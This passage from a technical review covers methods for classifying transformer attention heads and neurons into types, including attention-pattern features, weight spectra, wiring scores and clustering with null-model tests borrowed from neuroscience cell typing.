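5. Use the distances to place the heads on a map, where similar heads lie close together.

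The two heads in the example would now be far apart, because one cloud has two clumps and the other has a single clump between them. A rare behaviour can still be missed, because it adds only a few points to the cloud. Somebody also still has to think of the features. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt to avoid this by learning features from the patterns with a masked autoencoder.

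Another method is to compare whole attention patterns instead of features. Bali and colleagues' *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) correlates the attention profiles of heads in 17 models with two fixed templates, "repetition" and "novelty", and counts a correlation of at least 0.5 as a match. Because the templates are the same for every model, the shares of matching heads can be compared across models. Comparing whole patterns directly between two models requires both to split the text into the same tokens. If one model keeps "gleam" as one token and the other splits it into two, the rows and columns of their patterns no longer line up. Summary features, such as the share of attention on the previous token, can still be compared.

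Attention patterns show where a head attends, but not what information it moves. They show the difference between the fuzzy heads in Claude Haiku 3.5 and literal induction heads, because the two kinds match tokens differently and then copy in the same way. But if two heads attend to the same token, and one copies it while the other writes its successor, the patterns don't show the difference.

### The weights of one head

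Weights do not depend on any input text, so measuring them avoids the problem of choosing a sample. In GPT-2 small, a head's QK matrix has 768 rows and 768 columns, but it is a product of two narrower matrices and has at most 64 nonzero singular values. Each singular value gives the strength of one pair of directions that the head uses to compare two tokens. Writing $\lambda_k$ for their squares, the participation ratio

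$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_k\lambda_k\right)^2}{\sum_k\lambda_k^2}$$

measures how many of these directions matter. If all 64 values are equal, the ratio is 64. If one is as large as the other 63 put together, and those are equal, it is about 3.9.

A random matrix also has unequal singular values, so these numbers are hard to interpret without a baseline. The standard baseline is the Marchenko–Pastur distribution, which describes the squared singular values of a large matrix of independent random numbers. A QK matrix is a product of two matrices, so its values spread beyond the Marchenko–Pastur limits even when nothing has been learned. *Singular Value Structure of Transformer Attention Heads*, an online analysis still marked as work in progress, therefore uses simulated products of random matrices with GPT-2's dimensions as its baseline. Head 6 of layer 7 follows this baseline closely,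 while head 0 of layer 1 has several values far above it. Most GPT-2 heads have participation ratios near the random value, and the ratios tend to be lower in larger models.

A trained head can have a near-random spectrum, because training can turn its directions towards something useful without making any of them much stronger than the rest. Unusually large values are better evidence that something was learned, but there is no exact cutoff for "unusual". *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (2026) uses the Marchenko–Pastur limit as its main threshold, but describes it as only approximate because trained weights are not Gaussian and can have heavy tails. In *Single-Head Attention in High Dimensions*, Boncoraglio, Erba and colleagues (2025) derived the whole spectrum for a single simplified head trained on synthetic tasks, and it also has isolated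 outliers. Training in general can therefore be expected to produce outliers, so they are not evidence of any particular function.

Singular value spectra can be compared across training runs because rotating the residual stream changes the directions in the QK matrix but not its singular values. The overall scale of the spectrum is less reliable. Typical QK entries differ in size by a factor of 5 to 10 between the Llama and Mistral models in *Singular Value Structure of Transformer Attention Heads*, which attributes this to different normalization conventions. The participation ratio does not depend on scale. Entropy, another measure of the spectrum's shape, correlates so closely with the participation ratio in GPT-2 that using both would mostly count the same property twice. The ratio of the largest to the smallest squared singular value is about 4 for most GPT-2 heads but reaches the millions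 in some other models, possibly because of numerical error. Without rescaling, this ratio could dominate a clustering.

The main drawback is that a spectrum discards the directions. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, found that these directions robustly align with features in a model where the features can be observed directly, and showed theoretically that this alignment is expected under a range of conditions. If the same holds in large models, a head that matches names and a head that matches punctuation could have identical spectra and differ only in their directions.

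### Wiring between heads

Heads also differ in which other heads they read from and write to. Elhage and colleagues measured this with what later researchers call the Composition Score. To see how far an earlier head $h$ affects the keys of a later head $h'$, they computed

$$\mathrm{CS}=\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{h'}\,W_{OV}^{h}\rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{h'}\rVert_F\;\lVert W_{OV}^{h}\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is high when $h$ writes most strongly in the directions where $h'$ reads most strongly.

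Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, argue that a few strong directions can dominate this score. Their alternative ignores strength. The output weights of $h$ define a 64-dimensional subspace $\mathcal S$ of the residual stream, which contains everything the head can write. The key weights of $h'$ define another, $\mathcal S'$, which contains everything its keys can read. The first principal angle, $\theta_1$, is the smallest angle between any direction in $\mathcal S$ and any direction in $\mathcal S'$. The second is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to that first pair, and so on up to $\theta_{64}$. The Projection Kernel is

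$$\mathrm{PK}(\mathcal S,\mathcal S')=\sum_{i=1}^{64}\cos^2\theta_i .$$

The Projection Kernel ranges from 0, when the later head's keys can read nothing the earlier head writes, to 64, when the subspaces are the same. For example, two planes in three-dimensional space that meet at 60 degrees share a line, so the first angle is 0 and the second is 60 degrees. Their Projection Kernel is $1+0.25=1.25$ out of a possible 2.

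Suppose two heads each use two directions, one ten times as strong as the other, and share exactly one of them, with the other two perpendicular. The Projection Kernel is 1 whichever direction they share. The Composition Score is 0.99 if it is the strong direction of both heads and 0.01 if it is the weak direction of both. Ignoring strength may not be an improvement, since a strong direction may well carry most of what one head passes to another. We have to test both scores on known cases to see which does better.

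Yamagiwa and colleagues compared the Projection Kernel and the Composition Score on the two strongest previous-token heads and the two strongest induction heads in a two-layer model. The Projection Kernel was high for both pairs that link a previous-token head to the top induction head, and low for all others. The Composition Score was high for only one of those pairs and noisier elsewhere. In GPT-2 small, they scored all 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later head. The two measures agreed well overall, with rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3% on either measure, the correlations fell to between −0.25 and 0.19, so the measures differ most on the strongest connections, which a researcher would look at first.

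They then tested whether high-scoring pairs pick out the 36 heads that already had a functional label from work on the Mary-and-John task. The average area under the precision–recall curve was 0.395 for the Projection Kernel and 0.265 for the Composition Score. A random ordering would score about 0.25, because a quarter of the heads have labels, so the Composition Score barely beat chance. The Projection Kernel also scored higher in BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct. In GPT-2 small, however, two general-purpose similarity measures did better than the Projection Kernel for connections from one head's output to another's values.

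A taxonomy requires a slightly different test, of whether heads of one type read and write in similar places. Yamagiwa and colleagues tested this by comparing queries with queries, keys with keys and so on, and checking whether heads with the same label scored highest. The Projection Kernel again did best, but its average area under the precision–recall curve was only 0.047. This is well above chance, because same-label pairs are rare (only 15 of more than 10,000 pairs are pairs of induction heads), but it is far too low to sort heads into types by wiring alone.

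Wiring is more useful for suggesting where to look. In GPT-2 small, head 7 of layer 4 had high Projection Kernel scores with many other heads, both as reader and as writer. This led Yamagiwa and colleagues to check its attention pattern, and they found that it is an identity head, which attends mostly from each token to itself. They could not have identified it as one from the Projection Kernel alone. The measure also leaves out the MLP layers and the normalization steps, and it misses some connections that Wang and colleagues had found by experiment.

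### Why overlap works only inside one model

The Projection Kernel assumes that both subspaces lie in the same residual stream. If the columns of $U$ and $U'$ are orthonormal bases for the two subspaces, the kernel equals $\lVert U^\top U'\rVert_F^2$. Rotating the whole stream by $R$ doesn't change this value, because $(RU)^\top(RU')=U^\top U'$.

Each training run gives the residual stream its own arbitrary orientation. The overlap between heads from two runs therefore depends on $U^\top R\,U'$, where $R$ is an unknown rotation, and two heads that do exactly the same job can score the same as two random subspaces. In GPT-2 small, the score for random subspaces averages $64^2/768\approx5.3$, with a standard deviation of about 0.11. If the two streams have different widths, the overlap is undefined. Researchers can align the streams first, but the result then depends on the quality of the alignment.

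The random value is also a useful baseline within one model. A score of 5.3 is uninformative, even though it is well above 0. Yamagiwa and colleagues advise caution in using the random value for significance tests, because even the weight pairings that look most random have a noticeably different spread from truly random ones.

### Typing nerve cells by their connections

*Connectivity Is All You Need* (Schwartzman, Jourdan and colleagues, 2025) gets around a similar problem in biology with NTAC, an algorithm that sorts fly nerve cells using only their connections. NTAC describes each cell by how many synapses it receives from and sends to each cell type. With two types, A and B, a cell that receives 30 synapses from A and 10 from B, and sends none to A and 20 to B, becomes (30, 10, 0, 20).

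This is circular, because the descriptions depend on the types they are used to assign. NTAC starts from a few cells that people have labelled and gives all the others one arbitrary label. It then recomputes every description, gives each of the other cells the label of the pre-labelled cell it most resembles, and repeats. In the fly's visual system, labels for 2% of the cells were enough to type the rest with more than 95% accuracy. A classifier based on cell shape stayed below 50% even with 35% of the cells labelled. With no labels at all, a version of NTAC reached about 70%. Biologists often use connections to refine the reference types, which probably inflates NTAC's figures. In the central brain, where most types have only a few cells, classifying by shape worked about as well as classifying by connections.

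Researchers can borrow NTAC's practice of describing a unit by the types of its partners instead of by individual partners. Each overlap is computed inside one model, but "high overlap with previous-token heads" still has meaning in another training run, while "high overlap with head 11 of layer 4" does not. For each head, researchers could average its Projection Kernel with the heads of each known type, subtract the random value, and use the results as columns to compare across runs.

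NTAC's weaknesses would probably be worse in neural networks. It makes errors at the edges of a dataset, where some of a cell's partners are missing, and a wiring diagram that leaves out the MLP layers has missing partners everywhere. It also works best with large types. Types in the visual system average more than 100 cells each, while GPT-2 small has only 144 heads in total. NTAC could separate some cell types in a larger dataset that it could not separate in a restricted one, so if it failed to distinguish two types of head by their wiring, that would not show that they are the same.

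### Neurons

Researchers studying neurons face a simpler version of the same choice. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, ran five GPT-2 models with different seeds on the same 100 million tokens and correlated every neuron in one model with every neuron in the others. The best match among tens of thousands of candidates will look good partly by luck. To allow for this, they randomly mixed each layer's activations, which roughly preserves the layer's information but destroys its individual neurons, and subtracted the best correlation with the mixed activations. In GPT-2 medium, about 1.3% of neurons had a best correlation more than 0.5 above this baseline, a cutoff they acknowledge is arbitrary. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) uses the same cutoff with 5 million tokens. In a sample that small, a neuron that responds to a rare subject may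 fire too seldom to give a reliable correlation.

Gurnee and colleagues used correlations to find a neuron's counterparts in other runs, and summary statistics to describe what kind of neuron it was. The statistics included how often a neuron is active, how lopsided its activations are, the size of its weights and how selectively its output favours certain tokens. The researchers expressed each statistic as a percentile within the neuron's layer, which allows comparison across layers and models. Neurons with good matches in other runs tended to be active rarely but strongly, as one would expect if each responds to one specific thing.

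Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, classified neurons by their weights, without using any text. In many recent models, each neuron has two weight vectors that read from the residual stream (a gate vector and an input vector) and one that writes to it. The cosines between these vectors show how a neuron's output relates to what it detects. An enrichment neuron writes more of the direction it detects, and a depletion neuron removes it. Gerstner and Schütze defined six such classes and found that, in 12 models, enrichment dominates the early-middle layers and depletion is more common later. They counted a cosine as clearly different from zero if its absolute value was above 0.5. This threshold is far above chance, since random vectors with 3,000 entries typically have cosines of about ±0.02, but two directions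 that count as the same can still be almost 60 degrees apart.

The cosines are comparable across models because each one involves vectors from a single neuron, which rotate together. But classifying neurons by these cosines puts an enrichment neuron for French in the same class as one for chemistry. Activations on shared text easily separate the two, but may not show that both neurons treat their inputs in the same way.

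### Choosing among the measurements

A taxonomy meant to hold across training runs has to come from clustering on measurements that mean the same thing in each run. For attention heads, this favours features of attention patterns on a broad range of text, plus some measure of what the OV matrix does. QK spectra and wiring can then serve as separate evidence for testing the clusters. The measurements also need weighting, because if 21 of them describe attention and one describes output, an unweighted clustering will mostly sort heads by attention.

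| Measurement | What it captures | What it misses | Comparable across models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance features | How far a head attends, and its attention to special tokens | Direction, content, what the head moves | Yes, on similar text |
| Clouds of pattern features | How attention varies between prompts | What the head moves; patterns nobody made a feature for | Yes, on the same prompts |
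| Whole attention patterns | The exact positions attended to | What the head moves | Only if the models split text into the same tokens |
| Output size | How much a head contributes on a given text | What it contributes | Yes, relative to the layer average |
| QK spectrum | How many directions a head uses to match tokens | Which directions; the OV matrix | Yes for its shape, not for its scale |
| Composition Score, Projection Kernel | Which heads can read what others write | Whether they do so on real text; MLP layers | No, unless averaged by type of partner |
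| Neuron activations on shared text | Which inputs a neuron responds to | Its effect on the output | Only if the models split text into the same tokens |
| Cosines between a neuron's weights | Whether it adds to or removes what it detects | What it detects | Yes, for neurons of the same design |

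## Grouping components and testing whether real groups exist

Once researchers have chosen their measurements, they can treat each head as a point in a space with one dimension per measurement. A clustering algorithm puts nearby points in the same group. Many algorithms return groups even from data that contain none, but it is harder to show that the same groups would appear in a different sample, and harder still to show that the heads fall into groups at all.

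### Two ways to cluster

The k-means algorithm that Guan and colleagues used takes a preset number of groups, $k$, and does the following:

1. Place $k$ centres among the points, often at random.
2. Assign each point to its nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the average of the points assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no point changes group.

The result of k-means depends on where the centres start, so researchers usually run it several times and keep the version in which points lie closest to their centres. K-means returns $k$ groups whatever the data look like, and it puts every point in one of them. Suppose 100 heads have previous-token scores spaced evenly from 0 to 1. With $k=2$, k-means splits them at 0.5 into "low" and "high" groups, although the heads at 0.49 and 0.51 are nearly the same.

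Density methods look for crowded regions separated by sparse ones. In HDBSCAN, a widely used example, the researcher sets a minimum cluster size instead of a number of clusters:

1. For each point, measure the distance to, say, its fifth-nearest neighbour. This is short in crowded regions and long in sparse ones.
2. Redefine the distance between two points as the largest of three numbers: their actual distance and the two neighbour distances from step 1. This moves isolated points away from everything else.
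3. Join all the points into a tree with the shortest possible links, then cut the links one at a time, longest first.
4. When a cut breaks a group in two, count both parts as new clusters if each reaches the minimum size. Treat a smaller part as stray points.
5. Keep the clusters that last through the widest range of cuts, and label the remaining points as noise.

HDBSCAN may therefore leave many points out, and handling them is a separate problem. It can also miss small types. With a minimum cluster size of five, for example, it could not return GPT-2 small's three name movers as their own cluster. Pooling heads from 20 training runs would help, since there might then be about 60 name movers.

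Both methods work poorly with hundreds of measurements, because distances between points become more alike as dimensions are added, so researchers often compress the data first. UMAP, a popular tool for this, is designed to keep each point's nearest neighbours close, but it preserves larger distances much less reliably. It can exaggerate gaps or create them, so well-separated clusters on a UMAP plot are weak evidence of real groups.

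### Repeating the clustering on resampled data

Cell-atlas researchers rarely trust a single clustering. One common procedure, available in a software package called hicat, goes like this:

1. Select the genes whose activity varies most between cells.
2. Cluster the cells on those genes.
3. Within each cluster, select the most variable genes again and recluster. Continue until no cluster splits into parts that differ by more than a set threshold.
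4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 many times, typically 100, each time on a random 80% of the cells.
5. For every pair of cells, calculate how often they end up together.

Step 3 is there because the genes that separate the largest groups can hide finer differences. The same problem probably arises with attention heads. Attention to the first token varies so much between heads that it could dominate the first round, and the difference between duplicate-token and induction heads might appear only among heads that attend elsewhere.

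The result of step 5 is a matrix of co-clustering rates:

$$C_{ij}=\frac{\text{repeats in which } i \text{ and } j \text{ share a cluster}}{\text{repeats that include both } i \text{ and } j}.$$

If each repeat samples 80% of the cells, a given pair appears together in about 64 of 100 repeats. If the two cells share a cluster in 61 of those, their co-clustering rate is 0.95. The final clusters are groups of cells that have high rates with each other and low rates with other cells.

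Oliver, Florez-Paz and colleagues (2021), in *Molecular correlates of muscle spindle and Golgi tendon organ afferents*, applied hicat to the nerve cells that report muscle stretch and force in mice. They collected 480 cells from six animals and discarded more than half, mostly because of contamination from neighbouring cells. Anatomists recognized three kinds of these nerve cells, so the team expected two or three clusters. They found five main clusters and dropped another five that had fewer than 15 cells each. By checking marker genes in intact tissue, they matched two of the main clusters to known kinds, and they suspect that the other three belong to the third kind. They could not have determined from resampling alone whether the five clusters were separate types.

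Researchers clustering attention heads should resample whole models as well as heads, because the heads in one model are trained together and share a residual stream, so they are not independent. With 20 training runs of GPT-2 small, there are 2,880 heads. If researchers only drop heads at random, every run still contributes to every sample, along with any peculiarities of that run. A better method is to draw 16 of the 20 runs first and then 80% of the heads in each. If a cluster's boundary moves when particular runs are left out, it depended on those runs. Two heads from different runs appear together in about 40% of repeats under this method, so getting 100 comparisons per pair takes around 250 repeats.

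Resampling models can fail to expose a cluster that exists in only one run. Its members enter the calculation only when that run is in the sample, and they may then be grouped together every time, which would put their co-clustering rates close to 1. Researchers therefore need to examine the rates between heads from different runs separately, or reject clusters in which most members come from one run.

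### Clustering attention patterns instead of heads

The largest clustering of attention data so far, in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, groups attention patterns rather than heads. It covers three StarCoder2 code-writing models, with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters. The researchers treated each attention pattern as a 256 by 256 greyscale image, with one pixel for each pair of tokens. They divided the image into squares, hid half of them, and trained a network called a masked autoencoder to fill in the missing squares. They first had to put the attention weights on a logarithmic scale, because a few tokens receive most of the attention and the network otherwise failed to reconstruct the rest. The trained network summarizes any pattern in 512 numbers.

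To get patterns worth clustering, the researchers gave the models 11 tasks. In nine of them, the model had to fill in a particular part of a Java file: a name, one of three kinds of value, one of three kinds of operator, a closing bracket or a line ending. The tenth used gaps at random places in the code, and the last was a baseline that replaced the code with random tokens. With 10,000 inputs per task, every head produced 110,000 patterns, for a total of 79 million in the smallest model and 211 million in the largest. Clustering them all together would have taken too much computing power, so the researchers clustered each head's patterns separately. They compressed the 512 numbers to 8 with UMAP and then ran HDBSCAN, which meant 1,920 clusterings for the largest model.

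The clusters are therefore groups of patterns produced by one head. Biologists distinguish a cell's type, which for a nerve cell normally lasts for life, from its state, which changes with activity, stress or time of day. A cluster is more like a state, because a head produces its patterns on some inputs and not on others. In the 3B model, most heads had only a few clusters. Many heads in the 7B model had more, particularly in later layers, and the 15B model had fewer of these varied heads than the 7B. These counts are useful evidence of how many things a head does, but they don't show which heads are alike. Each head was clustered separately, so cluster 3 of one head has no connection with cluster 3 of another.

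States could still help identify types. Researchers could take 1,000 patterns from each head and cluster them together, which for the 3B model means 720,000 patterns instead of 79 million. Each head would then have a profile, such as 70% diagonal stripes and 30% vertical lines, and researchers could cluster the heads by their profiles.

The random-token baseline tests whether heads produce the same patterns whatever they read. On real code, the researchers saw diagonals that resembled induction, vertical lines where many tokens attend to the same one, and square blocks that they had not seen described before. On random tokens, they found little recognizable structure apart from one diagonal pattern, and no squares. They compared only a handful of examples, by eye. The comparison suggests that the squares depend on structure in the text, but it doesn't test whether the clusters are separate.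 To test that, the researchers would have to run simulated data without groups through both UMAP and HDBSCAN and count the resulting clusters.

They also tested each autoencoder on attention patterns from models it had not been trained on. The table gives the average reconstruction error, in thousandths.

| Autoencoder trained on | Tested on 3B | Tested on 7B | Tested on 15B |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2 3B | 7.07 | 7.78 | 9.53 |
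| StarCoder2 7B | 7.55 | 7.17 | 9.29 |
| StarCoder2 15B | 9.57 | 10.05 | 7.59 |

*Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* describes the degradation as minimal when an autoencoder reconstructs attention patterns from a model it wasn't trained on, because the errors are often within one standard deviation of each other. That seems fair for the two smaller models, where each autoencoder does only 7% to 9% worse on the other model's patterns than the autoencoder trained on them. But the errors are 22% to 26% higher when the smaller models' autoencoders reconstruct the 15B model's patterns, and 35% to 40% higher when the 15B autoencoder reconstructs theirs. The standard deviations are large, probably because some patterns are harder to reconstruct than others, so average errors can differ substantially and still be within one standard deviation. The encoder could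 serve as a shared measurement for models of similar size, but across larger gaps a head might seem different partly because the encoder fits it less well.

The cluster labels help predict whether StarCoder2 will complete code correctly. A classifier given only the cluster each head's pattern fell into predicted this with 55% to 70% accuracy, depending on the task, on data where half the completions were correct. But this doesn't show that the clusters are real groups, because arbitrary slices of a continuum would also be predictive. Dividing people into "short" and "tall", for example, helps predict their weight.

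### Groups or slices of a continuum

A clean co-clustering matrix doesn't prove that real groups exist either. When k-means is run on random 80% samples of the same 100 evenly spaced heads, the cut always falls close to 0.5, so only about half a dozen heads near the middle change clusters. Nearly every pair of the other heads has a co-clustering rate of 0 or 1, so the matrix shows two clean blocks even though the heads form no groups. The 96% agreement that Guan and colleagues found between random halves of their data could also occur without real groups.

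Scores for the quality of a clustering can mislead in the same way. The silhouette score compares $a$, a point's average distance to the rest of its own cluster, with $b$, its average distance to the nearest other cluster:

$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}.$$

A score near 1 means the point is well inside its cluster, and 0 means it is on the border. By a common rule of thumb, an average above 0.5 indicates reasonable structure. Splitting the 100 evenly spaced heads into two equal groups gives an average of about 0.63.

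The silhouette score needs to be compared with scores from a null model, meaning data that resemble the real measurements but contain no groups. Posani, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, made this comparison for nerve cells in 43 regions of the mouse cortex, recorded while mice turned a wheel to move an image. They described each cell by how strongly it responded to eight variables, such as the side the image appeared on, the mouse's choice and the movement of its whiskers. In each region with at least 50 usable cells, they ran k-means, choosing the $k$ that gave the best silhouette score. They then drew the same number of simulated cells from a single Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariances as the data. A Gaussian forms one smooth cloud of points, which may be long and thin but has no gaps. They clustered the simulated cells in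 the same way. After repeating the simulation many times, they checked whether the real score was unusually high compared with the simulated scores.

Real cells scored higher than simulated ones in only three regions, all primary sensory areas: one for vision, one for hearing and one for touch. In a frontal region, k-means had sorted the cells into groups that looked convincing when plotted, but simulated cells scored just as well. The scores also fell steadily from sensory regions to those involved in planning and decisions (a rank correlation of −0.63 with position in the hierarchy). When Posani and colleagues pooled cells from the regions that had failed the test, they found groups in two of four larger divisions and in the cortex as a whole, because the regions differed from one another even though the cells within each one did not form separate groups.

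The final version, published in *Nature* in 2026, has the same main finding, according to the Zuckerman Institute's *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*. Lorenzo Posani compares the result to a map of voters, where neighbourhoods lean clearly one way or the other but a closer look shows mixed opinions.

Depth could have the same effect on attention heads. If heads vary continuously within each layer, but early layers differ from late ones, pooling all the layers would produce an "early" group and a "late" group. Researchers should therefore run the test within narrow bands of layers as well as on the whole network.

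Posani and colleagues' null model would need some changes for attention heads. Many measurements of heads are shares between 0 and 1, with most heads near 0 and a few near 1. A Gaussian with the same mean and spread would give many heads impossible scores below 0. Real heads could then differ from the null just because their scores have a long tail. A better null model would keep the actual distribution of each measurement and the correlations between measurements, and randomize everything else. This test would be cautious, because any gap between groups that appears in a single measurement would also appear in the null model.

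A failed test is also weaker evidence against groups of heads than it might seem. Three name movers among 144 heads contribute about 2% of the average silhouette score, so they could form a perfectly distinct group and barely affect it. The ePAIRS test is better suited to small groups. *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations* applies it by treating each nerve cell's responses as a direction and taking the median angle between the cell and its three nearest neighbours. The test then compares these angles with those from a Gaussian null model. Tight clumps make the real angles smaller, even when the clumps are few and small. Posani and colleagues based their null model on the one in ePAIRS.

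Other researchers have found clearer groups in the cortex. *Categorical encoding of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex* reports that cells there fall into categories according to which part of a choice they represent. In The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories*, Liam Paninski, one of Posani's co-authors, suggests that such results may differ because experiments that lower a single electrode into the brain can miss quieter cells that respond to many things. Interpretability researchers run a similar risk when they study only the heads that matter most for one task. If they never measure the heads in between, the named heads will look more distinct than they are.

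Artificial neurons may be more specialized than cortical ones. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Nick Cammarata argues that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Cammarata co-wrote the 2020 article that described a neuron responding to both cat faces and cars, and he now attributes many such mixtures to flaws in early architectures and weak tools. He presents this as a working hypothesis. Even if it is right, neurons need not fall into groups, since each could have a clear function that no other neuron shares.

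### Building the groups in

Another test is to assume that groups exist and see whether the assumption helps. In *Learning to cluster neuronal function*, Nellen, Turishcheva and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict how nerve cells in the visual cortex of seven mice respond to images. Such a network learns a list of numbers for each cell that describes what the cell responds to. During training, they added a penalty that pulls these lists towards a set number of cluster centres. They reasoned that if the cells had real types, this should improve the predictions or make the clusters more consistent.

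They measured consistency by training the network three times from different seeds and comparing the clusters with the adjusted Rand index. The index counts how often two clusterings agree about whether a pair of cells belongs together, then corrects for chance:

$$\mathrm{ARI}=\frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{agreement expected by chance}}{\text{maximum agreement}-\text{agreement expected by chance}}.$$

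The index is 1 for identical clusterings and averages 0 for random ones. Nellen and colleagues first tested the method on marmoset retinal cells, which biologists have established fall into types. The index was 0.96, and the clusters closely matched the known types, including one with only five cells. This showed that the method could find groups where they existed.

Nellen and colleagues grouped cells from the mouse cortex into 5 to 60 clusters, in steps of 5. The penalty roughly doubled the index compared with fitting ordinary Gaussian clusters to the lists without it. But the index had no clear peak. If there were 30 real types, for example, it should have been highest near 30. They conclude that these cells probably form a continuum with some local structure.

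The baseline shows only whether the penalty makes clusters more consistent. It contains no simulated continuum, so it is not a null model in Posani and colleagues' sense. The evidence against types comes from the missing peak and is convincing mainly because the method worked on the retina. It isn't conclusive, since nested types could also blur the peak.

Judging the groups by the plots alone would have led to the wrong conclusion. As Nellen and colleagues strengthened the penalty, the cells separated into clearer islands on a two-dimensional map. Beyond a certain strength, though, the predictions got worse and the index stopped rising, which suggests that the penalty was creating islands by erasing real differences between cells.

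Researchers can apply both checks to attention heads. They can learn a description of each head from several different samples of text, cluster the heads into each possible number of groups, and look for a peak in agreement between the clusterings from different samples. Before concluding that no groups exist, they can add simulated heads in known groups, some with as few as three heads, and see whether the method finds them.

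### Splitting each cell in two

Two measurements of the same cell never agree perfectly, so some of the distance between cells is noise. In *An information theoretic approach to the functional classification of neurons*, Schneidman, Bialek and Berry (2002) measured this noise in 21 cells from a salamander's retina, which they recorded while playing the same 20-second flicker 100 times. They defined the distance between two cells as the information about a cell's identity lost by treating the two as one. Merging the closest cells step by step gave a tree that agreed with the traditional classes: 19 cells that respond quickly when the light dims, one that responds slowly, and one that responds when the light brightens. The 19 seemed to divide further into at least five subclasses, though without sharp boundaries.

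The team then split each cell's recordings at random into two sets of 50 repeats and clustered the 42 halves, calling two halves from the same cell siblings. Every half's nearest neighbour was its sibling. The distance between siblings shows how far apart two identical cells would appear, so it serves as the null model. Different cells were clearly further apart than that, so by this test every cell was unique. Two seconds of activity or less was enough to tell apart more than 90% of pairs.

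But individual cells can be unique and still belong to types, just as oak trees differ from one another and are all still oaks. The siblings test rules out only the idea that cells of one type are interchangeable copies, which most taxonomies don't require.

For attention heads, the equivalent is to measure each head on two separate halves of the text. A trained head normally gives the same attention pattern on the same text, so the noise comes almost entirely from the choice of text and shrinks as the sample grows. With enough text, nearly every head would be its own nearest neighbour, so the distances are more informative than the test result. If two heads in a proposed group are hardly further apart than the two measurements of a single head, the data are not enough to distinguish them. If distances within a group are nearly as large as those between groups, the group's boundary is doubtful.

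### Positional and content heads

*Commutator-Based Symmetry Analysis Identifies Replaceable Attention Heads in Transformers* (Thornton, 2026) reports a sharp division between "positional" attention heads, whose average attention depends only on the distance between tokens, and "content" heads, whose attention depends on more than distance. A previous-token head is the simplest positional case.

The score uses a head's attention matrix averaged over several texts, made symmetric so that attention from $i$ to $j$ equals attention from $j$ to $i$. Call this $R$. If attention depends only on distance, moving every token along by the same number of places leaves $R$ unchanged, at least when tokens pushed off the end reappear at the start. Let $\pi_g$ be the matrix that moves tokens by $g$ places. Then $\pi_gR=R\pi_g$ for a perfectly positional head, and the size of the difference shows how far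 a head is from that. For the $M$ possible shifts of a text of $M$ tokens, Thornton computes

$$\bar\delta(R)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{g}\frac{\lVert \pi_gR-R\pi_g\rVert_F}{\lVert\pi_g\rVert_F\,\lVert R\rVert_F}$$

and divides the result by its value for a random matrix of the same size. Thornton also tries shifts within blocks of tokens and keeps the best fit. A final score of 0 means that the head is perfectly positional, and 1 means that it has no more of this symmetry than the random matrix. Heads below 0.5 count as positional and heads above 0.9 as content.

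Thornton calls the division clean, with few heads in between. The counts don't support this very well:

| Model | Positional (below 0.5) | In between | Content (above 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 | 5 | 8 | 59 |
| GPT-2 small | 7 | 13 | 124 |
| GPT-2 medium | 4 | 23 | 357 |
| GPT-2 large | 11 | 53 | 656 |

In every model, more heads fall in the supposed gap than in the positional class. There might still be a small, separate clump at very low scores, but the totals look more like one large group with a long tail. The random matrix is a null model for a single head, so it can show that a head has more positional structure than chance would produce, but not that heads come in two groups. To test for two groups, Thornton would need to compare the distribution of scores across heads with a single-peaked distribution.

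The classification also depends on the choice of text. GPT-2 small has seven positional heads on Thornton's main set of four texts, but only three on a different set of six. Thornton attributes the changes to heads near the threshold and says that the core of the class is stable. But at least four heads left the class, and only two of the original seven were close to the 0.5 threshold.

The evidence that positional heads exist is better than the evidence for a gap. Thornton replaced their attention with fixed patterns that ignore the content of the text, then measured perplexity, which rises as a model's predictions get worse. Replacing the six most positional heads in GPT-2 small raised perplexity by 0.3%. Adding the seventh, which scored 0.467, brought the total increase to 2.5%. When Thornton also replaced the 13 heads in between, the increase was 15.6%. Perplexity rises more as the replaced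 heads get less positional, as expected if heads lie on a continuum. In GPT-2 large, however, replacing all 64 heads that scored below 0.9 slightly lowered perplexity. Every other model tested, including Pythia and Gemma-2-2B, had some positional heads, so the property recurs even if its boundary is arbitrary.

The division is a coarse classification. The content class contains 124 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, and they share only a high score. The positional class includes both head 11 of layer 4, a well-known previous-token head, and head 7 of the same layer, the identity head that Yamagiwa and colleagues found.

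## When to split a type and when to merge two

Every clustering method has a setting that controls how finely it divides the data. At a coarse setting, most of GPT-2 small's heads fall into one "content" class, and at a fine enough setting every head is its own type. Biologists have often chosen the level by eye. *CHOIR improves significance-based detection of cell types and states from single-cell data* (Sant, Mucke and Corces, 2024) describes a common routine in which analysts try several settings, keep the result that fits their intuition, and then merge or divide some clusters by hand. Because two careful analysts can get different sets of types from the same cells this way, several teams have adopted explicit rules. Most of them cluster finely first, then merge any pair of clusters that fails a test.

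### Thresholds for merging

One kind of rule adds up the evidence that two clusters differ. For each gene, Oliver and colleagues calculated a p-value, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the two clusters were really the same. They then computed

$$D=\sum_g -\log_{10}p_g$$

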